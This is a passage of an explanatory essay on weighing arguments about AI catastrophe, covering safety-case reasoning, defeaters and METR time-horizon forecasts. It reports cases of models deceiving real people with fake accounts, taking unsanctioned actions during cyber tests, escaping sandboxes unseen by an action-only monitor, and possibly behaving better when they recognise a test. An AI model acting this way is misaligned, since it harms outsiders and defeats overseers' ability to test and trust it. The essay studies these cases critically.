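Most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it to come from systems much more capable than today's. Both they and people who expect no catastrophe would predict that none has happened so far, so its absence is little evidence for either view. It does count against the view that present systems would have caused a catastrophe by now. Researchers also have no accepted method for demonstrating that a system much smarter than people is safe, so they would be unable to demonstrate it even if the system were perfectly safe. Their failure to do so is therefore weak evidence of danger. It would be much stronger evidence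 if they had a reliable method and systems kept failing the test.

It can still be right to act cautiously. *On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton 2018) discusses a person at a firing range who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded. She should handle it as if it were loaded, but she can infer only that it *might* be. Similarly, a regulator can have good reason to restrict a system that nobody has shown to be safe, without claiming that it is dangerous.

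An assessor can sometimes measure how sensitive a search is by testing it on known cases. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automated monitor to look for AI agents cheating in its tests, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. This gave an estimate of how many cases the monitor missed. AISI still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

### What a clean record can show

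Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that a system that has run for n hours without failing has about a 50% chance of running for another n without failing, if we know nothing else about it. One way to derive this is to treat every possible failure rate as equally likely at the start. After n failure-free hours, the chance of t more is then n/(n + t), which is one half when t equals n.

ChatGPT came out four years ago. By this rule, four years without an AI catastrophe would give a 50% chance of another four, and about a 5% chance of reaching 2100 without one. These figures shouldn't be used as forecasts, because we know much more about AI than how long it has gone without a catastrophe. But they show how little we can conclude from that record alone.

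Airliners have to meet a much higher standard, no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing this directly would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with a thousand copies of the system. Regulators certify airliners anyway, because they have good reasons to trust the design before testing starts. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely to be free of failure. At first, regulators also need assurance only for a few aircraft over a few months, and they can extend it as experience builds up. On this approach, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

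AI developers can accumulate hours much faster, since a million copies of a model running at once would reach a billion hours in six weeks. But the copies share the same flaws, and a billion hours of ordinary requests are little evidence of what any of them would do with an opportunity that none has had. Developers also replace their models every few months, so much of the record comes from models they no longer use. And they can't start with an aircraft engineer's confidence, because nobody understands AI models in as much detail as engineers understand aircraft.

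Even a careful safety analysis can be wrong, and that possibility may account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90% of newly certified types of airliner crash on at most one flight in ten million, while the other 10% crash on one flight in a hundred. A passenger who can't tell which kind she is boarding faces a risk of 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in a thousand. But a bad type has only a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a crash, so the estimated risk for a type that has done so falls to about 1.5 in ten million. The estimate falls this far because the bad types crash so often. If they crashed once in a million flights, 1,000 flights without a crash would barely change it.

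Records of survival can also mislead because they leave out what didn't survive. Bloomfield and Rushby retell the story of the statistician Abraham Wald, whose colleagues were advising the US Army Air Force on where to put armour. Returning planes had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. Wald recommended armouring the places without holes, because planes hit there hadn't come back. Similarly, nobody could study a record that included human extinction, and philosophers disagree about how much to discount the record we have for this reason. An assessor can largely avoid the problem by looking at smaller accidents and near misses, which leave witnesses.

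### Models that recognise a test

Testers can put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and see what it does, rather than wait for an accident. But the test is less likely to reveal misbehaviour if the model realises it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend.

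Suppose that an unsafe model passes a test 20% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 in favour of safety, and raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. If the unsafe model instead detects most tests and behaves well in them, so that it passes 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, and a pass raises the probability from 50% to only 51%. Ten passes in a row would have a combined ratio of only about 1.7, even if the results were independent.

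In this example, the unsafe model would reach a pass rate of 90% if it recognised seven tests in eight, always behaved well in those, and passed 20% of the rest (0.875 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9). AISI's figure of 96% is therefore high enough to matter. But a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and a safe model might suspect tests just as often. Awareness of testing is an undercutting defeater, so it is no reason to think the model unsafe.

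A model's awareness of being tested makes a pass less reassuring to the extent that it changes the model's behaviour, and developers publish little about how much it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's scoring linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A model could recognise every test and still act the same way elsewhere, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance. Testers could check for this by running the same task with and without the clues that give the test away. If the model behaved equally well in both versions, a pass would regain most of its value.

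Without such comparisons, even an improvement is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which had used fake identities to deceive real people. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Both would produce the same good results, so we can't tell from the results alone which explanation is right.

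Misbehaviour in a test seems to be important evidence even when the model believes that nobody real will be hurt, since a model that is too ready to believe this could do the same outside a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat it as such. The researchers recreated the original incident in simulation to test whether Mythos 5 misbehaved only because of such a belief. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

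Another option is to monitor models in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, but monitors can miss things too. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an AISI experiment in which researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A month without alarms from a monitor like this is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for Mythos 5.2 than for the earlier models.

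### From one incident to other systems

In an argument from example, someone describes a case in which something happened and concludes that it generally happens in cases of that kind. The critical questions are whether the case happened as described, whether it is typical, and whether special circumstances explain what happened.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its own incident as one of several across the industry in which AI agents did things during tests that their operators had not intended. One such case refutes the claim that AI agents never do this. To estimate how often it happens, we also need to count the tests in which nothing went wrong, which rarely make the news. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the total for one set of tests, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned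 actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%.

That figure comes from one model tested in unusual conditions. The testers had given it internet access and a hacking task, and were running it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate in everyday use could be far lower. But these conditions don't fully explain the behavior, because nobody had told the model to target outsiders, and other developers' models behaved similarly in the simulations. An assessor can reasonably conclude that several current models sometimes exceed their instructions when they pursue a difficult technical goal with few restrictions, but not that most agents do so in most settings. She would need a further argument about goals to predict that future systems will try to take permanent control.

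Several incidents with the same cause support a general conclusion less than their number suggests. If ten agents escape from ten cybersecurity tests, they might all be exploiting the same careless test design. An incident in a different kind of work, with a different developer's model, would add more evidence than another escape of this kind.

Laboratory demonstrations raise a different problem, because the experimenters chose the conditions to produce the behaviour. In the sandbox experiment they asked the model to escape, so the result is evidence about what the model can do and how well the monitor works. The 45% figure leaves out the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. The July incident is better evidence about what a model is inclined to do unasked. An argument for catastrophe needs both ability and inclination, and someone who cites the sandbox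 result as proof that AI is inclined to escape has confused the two. The same caution applies to reassuring demonstrations, because a model that refuses a harmful request in front of an audience has not been shown to refuse other requests, or the same request in different words.

### Extending a trend

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so people also forecast what AI will be able to do by extrapolating from measurements of existing models. The best-known measurements come from METR, which tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success on a task to the time a person needs to complete it. The model's 50% time horizon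 is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

The term "time horizon" causes confusion. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. It also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since many copies of the model could work on them separately.

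Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

It takes about 6.2 doublings to get from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. AI would reach that one-year horizon in autumn 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in mid-2030 at the old rate of seven months.

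Critics have found problems with the measurements. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR recruited many of its human testers through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour, which gave them little reason to hurry. When METR tried some tasks from its own codebase, its engineers finished them 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. This matters less for the forecast than it appears to, because if every horizon were 18 times too long but the doubling time were right, AI would reach the one-year mark only about 15 months later than forecast.

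An error in the doubling time would matter more, and Witkin argues that there probably is one. If experts would have cut the time taken on long tasks much more than on short ones, the true growth has been slower. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. He could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, which could still change the doubling time, and he asks METR for the data.

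Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made earlier progress look faster than it was. It doesn't easily explain the recent speed, because today's models are well past 30 minutes, and above that point Fithian found that equal multiples of time were nearly equal steps in difficulty.

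### From software tasks to catastrophe

Suppose that the measurements are sound. An arguer who wants to conclude that AI will be able to cause a catastrophe by some date still needs several side-claims:

- The horizon will keep doubling at something like the present rate.
- Success on METR's tasks carries over to real work.
- Progress on tasks that a computer can score carries over to tasks that require judgement, such as outmanoeuvring opponents.
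- A system that succeeds half the time is reliable enough to carry out a catastrophic plan.
- People who have AI systems of their own could not stop it.

A trend that has held steady for several years is less likely to stop abruptly, but the trend alone doesn't show that growth will continue, because whatever has driven it might run out. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no slowdown, but notes that a curve that later levels off looks the same early on. Anyone arguing from the trend therefore needs evidence about its causes, such as how much more computing power developers can buy and how much their AI systems speed up research.

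*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives direct evidence against a simple transfer to real work, using data on the work that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by only about 18 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies. Four months is a short period, but if this continues, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to real work.

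The side-claim about judgement is weaker still. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at nine benchmarks and found no area in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, though time horizons differed enormously between areas. But most benchmarks need answers that someone can check. The research group Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can score the answers and developers can train on the scores. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tasks. In one, AI models designed tests, and METR staff judged none of them useful. In the other, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a reason to expect AI to improve at a different rate in strategy and persuasion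 than in software, but not to assume that it isn't improving in those areas at all.

Unreliability could prevent some AI catastrophes but not others. A plan with ten essential steps, each with an even chance of success, works about once in a thousand attempts, and failed attempts would alert people to the danger. But if the system can retry failed steps, or thousands of copies can try at once without anyone noticing, an unreliable system may still succeed. We can't tell from METR's tasks which case applies, because very few of them penalize a single mistake.

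Time horizons don't measure how well people would defend themselves, and a capable system might never attempt a catastrophe. The software trend therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that AI will soon do much longer pieces of checkable technical work than it does today. This makes some routes to catastrophe more plausible, particularly those involving hacking or automated AI research, but each still needs its own argument.

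### Claims that AI cannot do something

Arguments for safety often rely on a claim that AI can't do something, and such claims have a poor record. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The forecasts of when AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad were five to ten years too late. Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, though the prediction has another year to come true.

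Other predictions have overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People retell the predictions that look most foolish, so famous failures can't show how often such predictions are wrong. Questions that forecasters answered in advance, like the one about the olympiad, are a fairer sample, but there aren't many of them yet.

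A true claim about what nobody has observed can also mislead readers. In its report of December 2025, AISI found no evidence yet that AI models spontaneously underperform on purpose or try to copy themselves, according to the law firm CMS's summary in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). The incidents of 2026 don't contradict this, since leaving a test environment is neither deliberate underperformance nor self-copying. But anyone who had taken the report to mean that models misbehave only when asked to would have been wrong within months.

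A model may fail a test of ability because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. The result also applies only to the model tested. METR's finding that AI models can't yet design useful tests is good evidence about the models of November 2026 but weak evidence about those of 2027. Anyone making an inability argument, such as a developer claiming that its model cannot add to cyber harm, should therefore name the model, describe how hard the testers tried to get its best performance, and give a date after which new tests are needed.

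## Finding objections and deciding which of them stand

Critical questions can miss a flaw peculiar to one argument. An assessor who adds only the objections that occur to her is likely to stop looking once she has confirmed what she already believed. She also needs other ways to search for objections, a record of what she finds, and rules for deciding how each objection affects the claim.

### Looking for objections

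To find objections, the assessor starts from the reconstructed argument, with its premises, warrants and side-claims written out, and asks the critical questions about each step. The assessor can then go through the argument again with guidewords. These come from hazard and operability studies, in which engineers take each part of a chemical plant and ask what would happen if there were no flow, more flow, reverse flow and so on. Barrett and colleagues suggest applying a fixed set of guidewords to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence in a safety case. The table below tries some of the usual guidewords on two premises, one from each side of the debate about AI.

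| Guideword | "Operators will switch off a system that misbehaves" | "A system with bad goals will try to take control" |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nobody has the authority to switch it off | Its goals don't extend beyond its current task |
| Part of | They stop one copy while others keep running | It wants control only of its own test scores |
| Late | They notice after it has copied itself elsewhere | It waits, and people improve their defences first |
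| Reverse | Stopping it does more harm, because hospitals rely on it | It gives up resources so that nobody becomes suspicious |
| Other than | They stop the wrong system | It gets what it wants by trading with people |

Some of these objections will turn out to be unimportant, but few people would think of all ten without the prompts.

The assessor can also imagine that the conclusion proved wrong and explain how it happened, an exercise that project managers call a premortem. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe would suppose that it is 2100 and people are still in charge, then write a short history of how that came about. Someone who is confident that a model is safe would suppose that it caused a disaster and explain how. The story is useful if it identifies a premise that failed. For example, if people are still in charge because researchers learned to read a model's goals before releasing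 it, that is an objection to the premise that nobody will work out how to give AI systems acceptable goals.

Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to raise doubts about their own safety cases to guard against confirmation bias. But the people who wrote an argument tend to share its assumptions, so the assessor should also recruit outsiders who reject the conclusion or know a field the argument depends on. She could show some of them only one premise and its evidence, so that their opinion of the conclusion can't influence how they judge the premise.

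### Arguments that fit together too well

An argument in which everything fits may be a good one, or its author may have left out whatever didn't fit. Barrett and colleagues note that organisational myths, after-the-fact rationalisations and over-polished safety cases can all be highly coherent. They call this pathological coherence and offer six prompts for detecting it, which amount to the following questions:

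- Has the author excluded awkward facts?
- Does the author admit doubts about the details but let none of them affect the overall conclusion?
- Has the author seriously considered other explanations?
- Do the parts fit together only because the author has drawn the boundary of the system too narrowly?
- Has the author reported the views of experts who disagree, or smoothed them away?
- Does the author dismiss or explain away anomalies too easily?

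The question about boundaries would reveal the mistake if a developer tested a model on its own and declared it safe, although customers would connect it to their email and bank accounts. The question about anomalies would reveal a flaw in some arguments for catastrophe. A critic might treat a model's bad behaviour as evidence of bad goals, and its good behaviour as evidence that it is hiding them. This violates Bayes' rule, because if bad behaviour in a test raises the probability of bad goals, good behaviour in the same test must lower it, though perhaps only slightly if the model can recognise tests.

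Barrett and colleagues also recommend that a decision-maker who feels that something is wrong, but can't say what, look for an unexamined assumption or a missing fact. If she is still uneasy after the search, she records the unease as a defeater, and if not, she records that it was resolved. The team tried its method on a fictional robotics company and on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. These trials suggest that people can apply the method, but they don't show how often it finds flaws that ordinary reviewers would miss.

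### What to write down

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording an objection well. They then designed the Defeater Card, a one-page form that records what the objection is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, how people will deal with it, and its current status.

One of their examples concerns a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. The claim is that the drone reliably detects nearby hazards in the air. The objection is that its software combines radio signals, radar and camera images, and when these disagree it may alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The "why" entry reveals the engineers' unstated assumption that several sensors would back each other up, when in fact combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies their errors. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions.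 The proposed fix stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but some aircraft can't use it, and a risk of missing another aircraft remains. A reader can also see from the card that this fix deals with glare but not with radar clutter, which is also part of the objection.

The same form works for arguments about AI. Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent will not sabotage software in ordinary use, because it sabotaged nothing in 500 tests. An assessor objects that the agent may behave better when it recognises a test. Her card might look like this:

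| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Challenges the step from behaviour in tests to behaviour in ordinary use |
| Why | The step assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test |
| Who | An outside reviewer who has tested other AI agents |
| When | Before release, and again for each new version |
| Where | Long coding tasks with little supervision |
| How | Run each test with and without the clues that give it away |
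| Remaining risk | The agent may notice clues that the testers missed |
| Status | Open |

Gohar and colleagues consider it especially important to explain why an objection was dismissed, so that later readers can check the reasoning. They acknowledge that thorough records take time, and they have not yet studied how other people use the cards. For a magazine article or a blog post, the assessor could reasonably record only each objection, the step it challenges, why it matters, and its status.

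### Open, sustained, refuted or accepted

In Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield and Rushby describe, a defeater is open until somebody has finished investigating it. The investigator may then sustain it with a sound argument that it is true, refute it with a sound argument that it is false, or accept it as a residual doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat a claim with an open or sustained defeater as unsupported rather than false, because most defeaters only call a claim into question. Somebody has to finish investigating an open defeater, or change the argument, and possibly the system as well, if the defeater is sustained.

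If an objection leaves a claim unsupported, the claims that depend on it become unsupported too. But inferring that they are false, even when one of their premises is false, would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Suppose someone argues that AI will cause a catastrophe because it will have bad goals and will outwit us. Evidence that AI will have good goals would defeat this argument, but people might still cause a catastrophe by misusing AI.

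So "AI will cause a catastrophe" and "AI will not cause a catastrophe" can both be unsupported. This is not a problem for an aviation regulator, who can refuse to certify any aircraft whose safety claim is unsupported. But a reader who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is learns little from hearing that both claims face unanswered objections.

Anyone who accepts a residual doubt has to show that its risk is below some threshold for concern. Bloomfield and Rushby define this risk as the chance that the doubt was wrongly accepted, combined with the worst possible consequences. They use four grades:

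| Grade | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt poses a risk above the threshold | No |
| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if the group is manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in number and combined severity | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind are together below the threshold | Yes |

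For example, a program that checks software for errors may leave some points undecided, and the people who review them by hand will occasionally make a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such points might be acceptable but not a hundred. Warnings about programming style could be negligible however many there are.

The grades are harder to apply to a claim about AI catastrophe than to a narrow claim about one model in one setting, because the worst consequence of a mistake may be human extinction. The grade then depends almost entirely on how unlikely the mistake is, and for many doubts about future AI systems, nobody can show that it is unlikely enough to justify a lower grade. An honest assessor would have to grade most of these doubts as significant.

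### A claim, an objection and a reply

The coding agent example shows how the rules work over several rounds. At first the developer's claim is supported, because the agent passed all 500 tests. The assessor then objects that the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Her objection challenges the inference from test results to behaviour in ordinary use, so the claim becomes unsupported even before she has any evidence about this agent.

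The developer replies by running 200 pairs of tests. The two tests in each pair are identical, except that one lacks the clues that reveal it is a test. The agent behaves equally well in both versions, so the developer can now assert the opposite of the objection, that the agent does *not* behave better when it recognises a test. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of reply an exact defeater. If it is true, the objection is false, so the claim is supported again.

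It would not have been enough for the developer to reply only that the evidence of models recognising tests came from other companies' models. That reply would have cast doubt on the objection without refuting it, and under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules an objection in doubt still leaves the claim unsupported. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable when it is asking for permission to release something. In an argument about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, where neither side is asking for permission, the same rule gives an advantage to whoever raises objections.

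Next, the assessor reads the agent's written reasoning and finds that the agent suspected it was being tested in a third of the runs that were supposed to contain no clues. The paired tests therefore don't show what the developer thought they did. The reply is now unsupported, so the original objection stands again and the claim is once more unsupported.

The developer could now build better tests from recordings of real work, or narrow the claim to code that a person checks before anyone uses it. It could also ask the assessor to accept the objection as a residual doubt. She might agree if the agent writes only throwaway prototypes, since the worst outcome would be wasted work. But she should grade the doubt as significant if the agent writes the code that trains its successor.

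### Dung's abstract argumentation

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a more general way to settle chains like this in *On the Acceptability of Arguments* (1995). He ignored the content of the arguments and recorded only which arguments there are and which ones attack which. A set of arguments S defends an argument A if members of S attack every argument that attacks A. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. If we start with the empty set and apply F repeatedly until nothing changes, we get the grounded extension, which contains the arguments a cautious reader should accept.

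Let A be the developer's argument, B the objection about recognising tests, and C the reply from the paired tests. C attacks B, and B attacks A. Then:

F(∅) = {C}
F({C}) = {A, C}
F({A, C}) = {A, C}

Nothing attacks C, so even the empty set defends it. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so C defends A. Logicians say that C has reinstated A. Now let D be the finding that the agent still suspected tests, which attacks C:

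F(∅) = {D}
F({D}) = {B, D}
F({B, D}) = {B, D}

The reader should now accept the objection and give up the developer's argument. The two methods compare as follows:

| Arguments so far | Developer's claim, Assurance 2.0 | Objection, Assurance 2.0 | Developer's argument, Dung | Objection, Dung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supported | Not yet raised | Accepted | Not yet raised |
| A and B | Unsupported | Open | Rejected | Accepted |
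| A, B and C | Supported | Refuted | Accepted | Rejected |
| A, B, C and D | Unsupported | Unsupported | Rejected | Accepted |

The methods give different verdicts on the objection in the last row, and the Assurance 2.0 verdict seems better. The assessor found the paired tests inconclusive, which doesn't establish that the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Dung's framework accepts an argument unless another attacks it successfully, so it gives sensible results only if every argument on the list has some support to begin with.

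Dung's framework is more helpful when two arguments attack each other. The comparison with gorillas suggests that people will lose control of AI, and the comparison with corporations suggests that they will keep it. If these are the only arguments, the grounded extension is empty, so a cautious reader accepts neither. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't attack one another and that defend all their members. Each analogy forms one preferred extension, so a bolder reader could accept either analogy but not both. Bloomfield and Rushby designed their rules to find the contested parts of a safety case, not to draw conclusions from contradictory premises.

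Neither method represents how strong an objection is. In Dung's framework, a passing remark can defeat an argument as completely as a careful experiment can. A reinstated argument has the same status as one that nobody attacked, though the assessor should be less sure of the developer's claim if it now depends on the paired tests being reliable. Modgil and Prakken's ASPIC+ framework partly corrects this by ranking arguments, so that a rebuttal fails against a stronger argument, but a ranking doesn't show how much stronger the argument is. In Assurance 2.0, people grade the risk of the doubts they accept, but any open doubt makes a claim unsupported, whether the doubt is trivial or serious. An assessor needs numerical weights to represent partial support.

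### Supporting a claim by eliminating doubts

Most safety arguments give reasons to believe that a system is safe. The engineers John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein proposed eliminative argumentation, in which the arguer instead lists the reasons the system might not be safe and refutes each one. Similarly, to show that a lamp will light when switched on, an electrician would rule out a burnt-out bulb, a power cut and a disconnected switch. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be wrong. Engineers have used the method for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. In Assurance 2.0, a developer can do the same by attaching the counterclaim "the system is unsafe" to the claim "the system is safe" and trying to refute the counterclaim.

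Bloomfield and colleagues describe this as a contrary approach to assurance that some people favour. It is attractive because it makes people look for what could go wrong. The main objection is that the list may be incomplete. The lamp could still fail because somebody has unscrewed the bulb. Refuting every item therefore establishes the claim only with the side-claim that nothing is missing from the list. The electrician could add "there is some other reason" to the list, but she can't test for it as she would test a bulb. She can at best show that the search was thorough.

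Two reviewers can estimate how many objections they have missed by comparing their lists, much as biologists estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 objections and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's objections, so her 15 are probably about half of all there are, which puts the total at about 30. Together they have found 25, leaving about five still to find. This assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every objection was equally easy to find. In practice both will tend to miss the objections that are hard to find, so five is probably too low.

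An incomplete list is a particular problem for claims about AI systems smarter than their testers, because such a system may find a route that no tester imagined. But arguments for catastrophe have the same weakness when they work by elimination. Refuting every published plan for controlling superhuman AI does not show that no plan could work, though years of unsuccessful searching by many capable people would be some evidence that a workable plan is hard to find.

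### Who judges objections well

Language models can now produce objections much faster than people can review them. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) studied 171 objections that an AI system had generated in an earlier project to two safety cases, for a car's adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Two human reviewers had scored each objection on what flaw it identified, where in the case the flaw was, and why it mattered. For each of these three elements, they gave 0 if it was missing or didn't meet the requirements, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

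Rohlinger and colleagues measured the reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The results were:

| Element | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
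| Why | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The reviewers agreed least about why an objection mattered, which is a serious problem because deciding whether an objection stands depends on that. But the negative figure makes their disagreement look worse than it was. In the cruise-control case, they gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 objections, or 56%. Both gave the top score so often that we would expect 57% agreement by chance. With only two reviewers, we can't tell whether other experts would have disagreed as much.

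Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on the objections that both reviewers had scored alike. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 would mean that it labelled every objection correctly. The program is useful for sorting a long list, but it may not do well on difficult objections because it was trained on ones the reviewers agreed about. More importantly, neither the reviewers' scores nor the program's labels measure whether an objection is true. A specific, relevant and reasonable objection can still have a good answer.

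*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related kind of judgement by asking AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time. Afterwards, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Each researcher was compared with two others from a separate discussion, so the improvement wasn't just due to people deferring to their partners. Part of it probably came from leaving out the less confident judgements.

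The final test has 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Researchers agree on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, give or take about 10 percentage points. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so they may have been little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance even though they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

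One commenter on the online post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and choosing a research proposal is different from judging an objection. Even so, the two studies are a reason to let AI generate objections but have people decide which ones stand. Those people would do well to follow the procedure in *TASTE* and judge alone before discussing, since some of the researchers had disagreed only because one of them had misread a proposal.

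### Common failures

Counting objections is a poor way to judge an argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein write 2|3 when an arguer has eliminated two of three listed doubts, but the remaining one may matter more than the other two combined. A long list can also contain the same objection several times. If a critic says an AI system won't be able to plan ahead, pursue long projects or coordinate its copies, each time because of poor memory, a single improvement in memory would answer all three objections. The assessor should group objections by the premise they challenge and ask, for each group, how much of the argument would remain if those objections were right.

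Authors may also answer only the objections they find easy. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and say that their cards can't prevent it, because an author can leave out a serious objection or classify it as minor. Someone who argues that AI is safe might reply at length to the idea that machines will hate us, which few experts hold, and ignore the argument that a system could do great harm without hating anyone. Someone who fears a catastrophe might answer the claim that computers can never be intelligent and ignore the argument that intelligent systems will remain under control. A simple check is to ask a few capable opponents for their best objection and see whether the author has answered it.

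Other objections are too vague to answer. Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". People are similarly vague about AI when they say that complex systems always surprise us or that society has always adapted. Either remark could lead to a good objection, so the assessor shouldn't dismiss it immediately. She can ask the person who made it which step of the argument it challenges and what we would expect to observe if it were right. If nobody can say after a proper search, she can dismiss the doubt and record why. Otherwise anyone could keep any claim unsupported indefinitely by saying that something feels wrong with it.

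## Putting numbers on evidence, steps and whole arguments

An objection often weakens a claim without defeating it, and an assessor needs numbers to say by how much. She can start with her confidence in the evidence and work through the steps to the conclusion. Each calculation is short, but it is easy to choose the wrong one, and the same estimates can produce near-certainty or hardly any confidence depending on which one she uses.

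### What one piece of evidence adds

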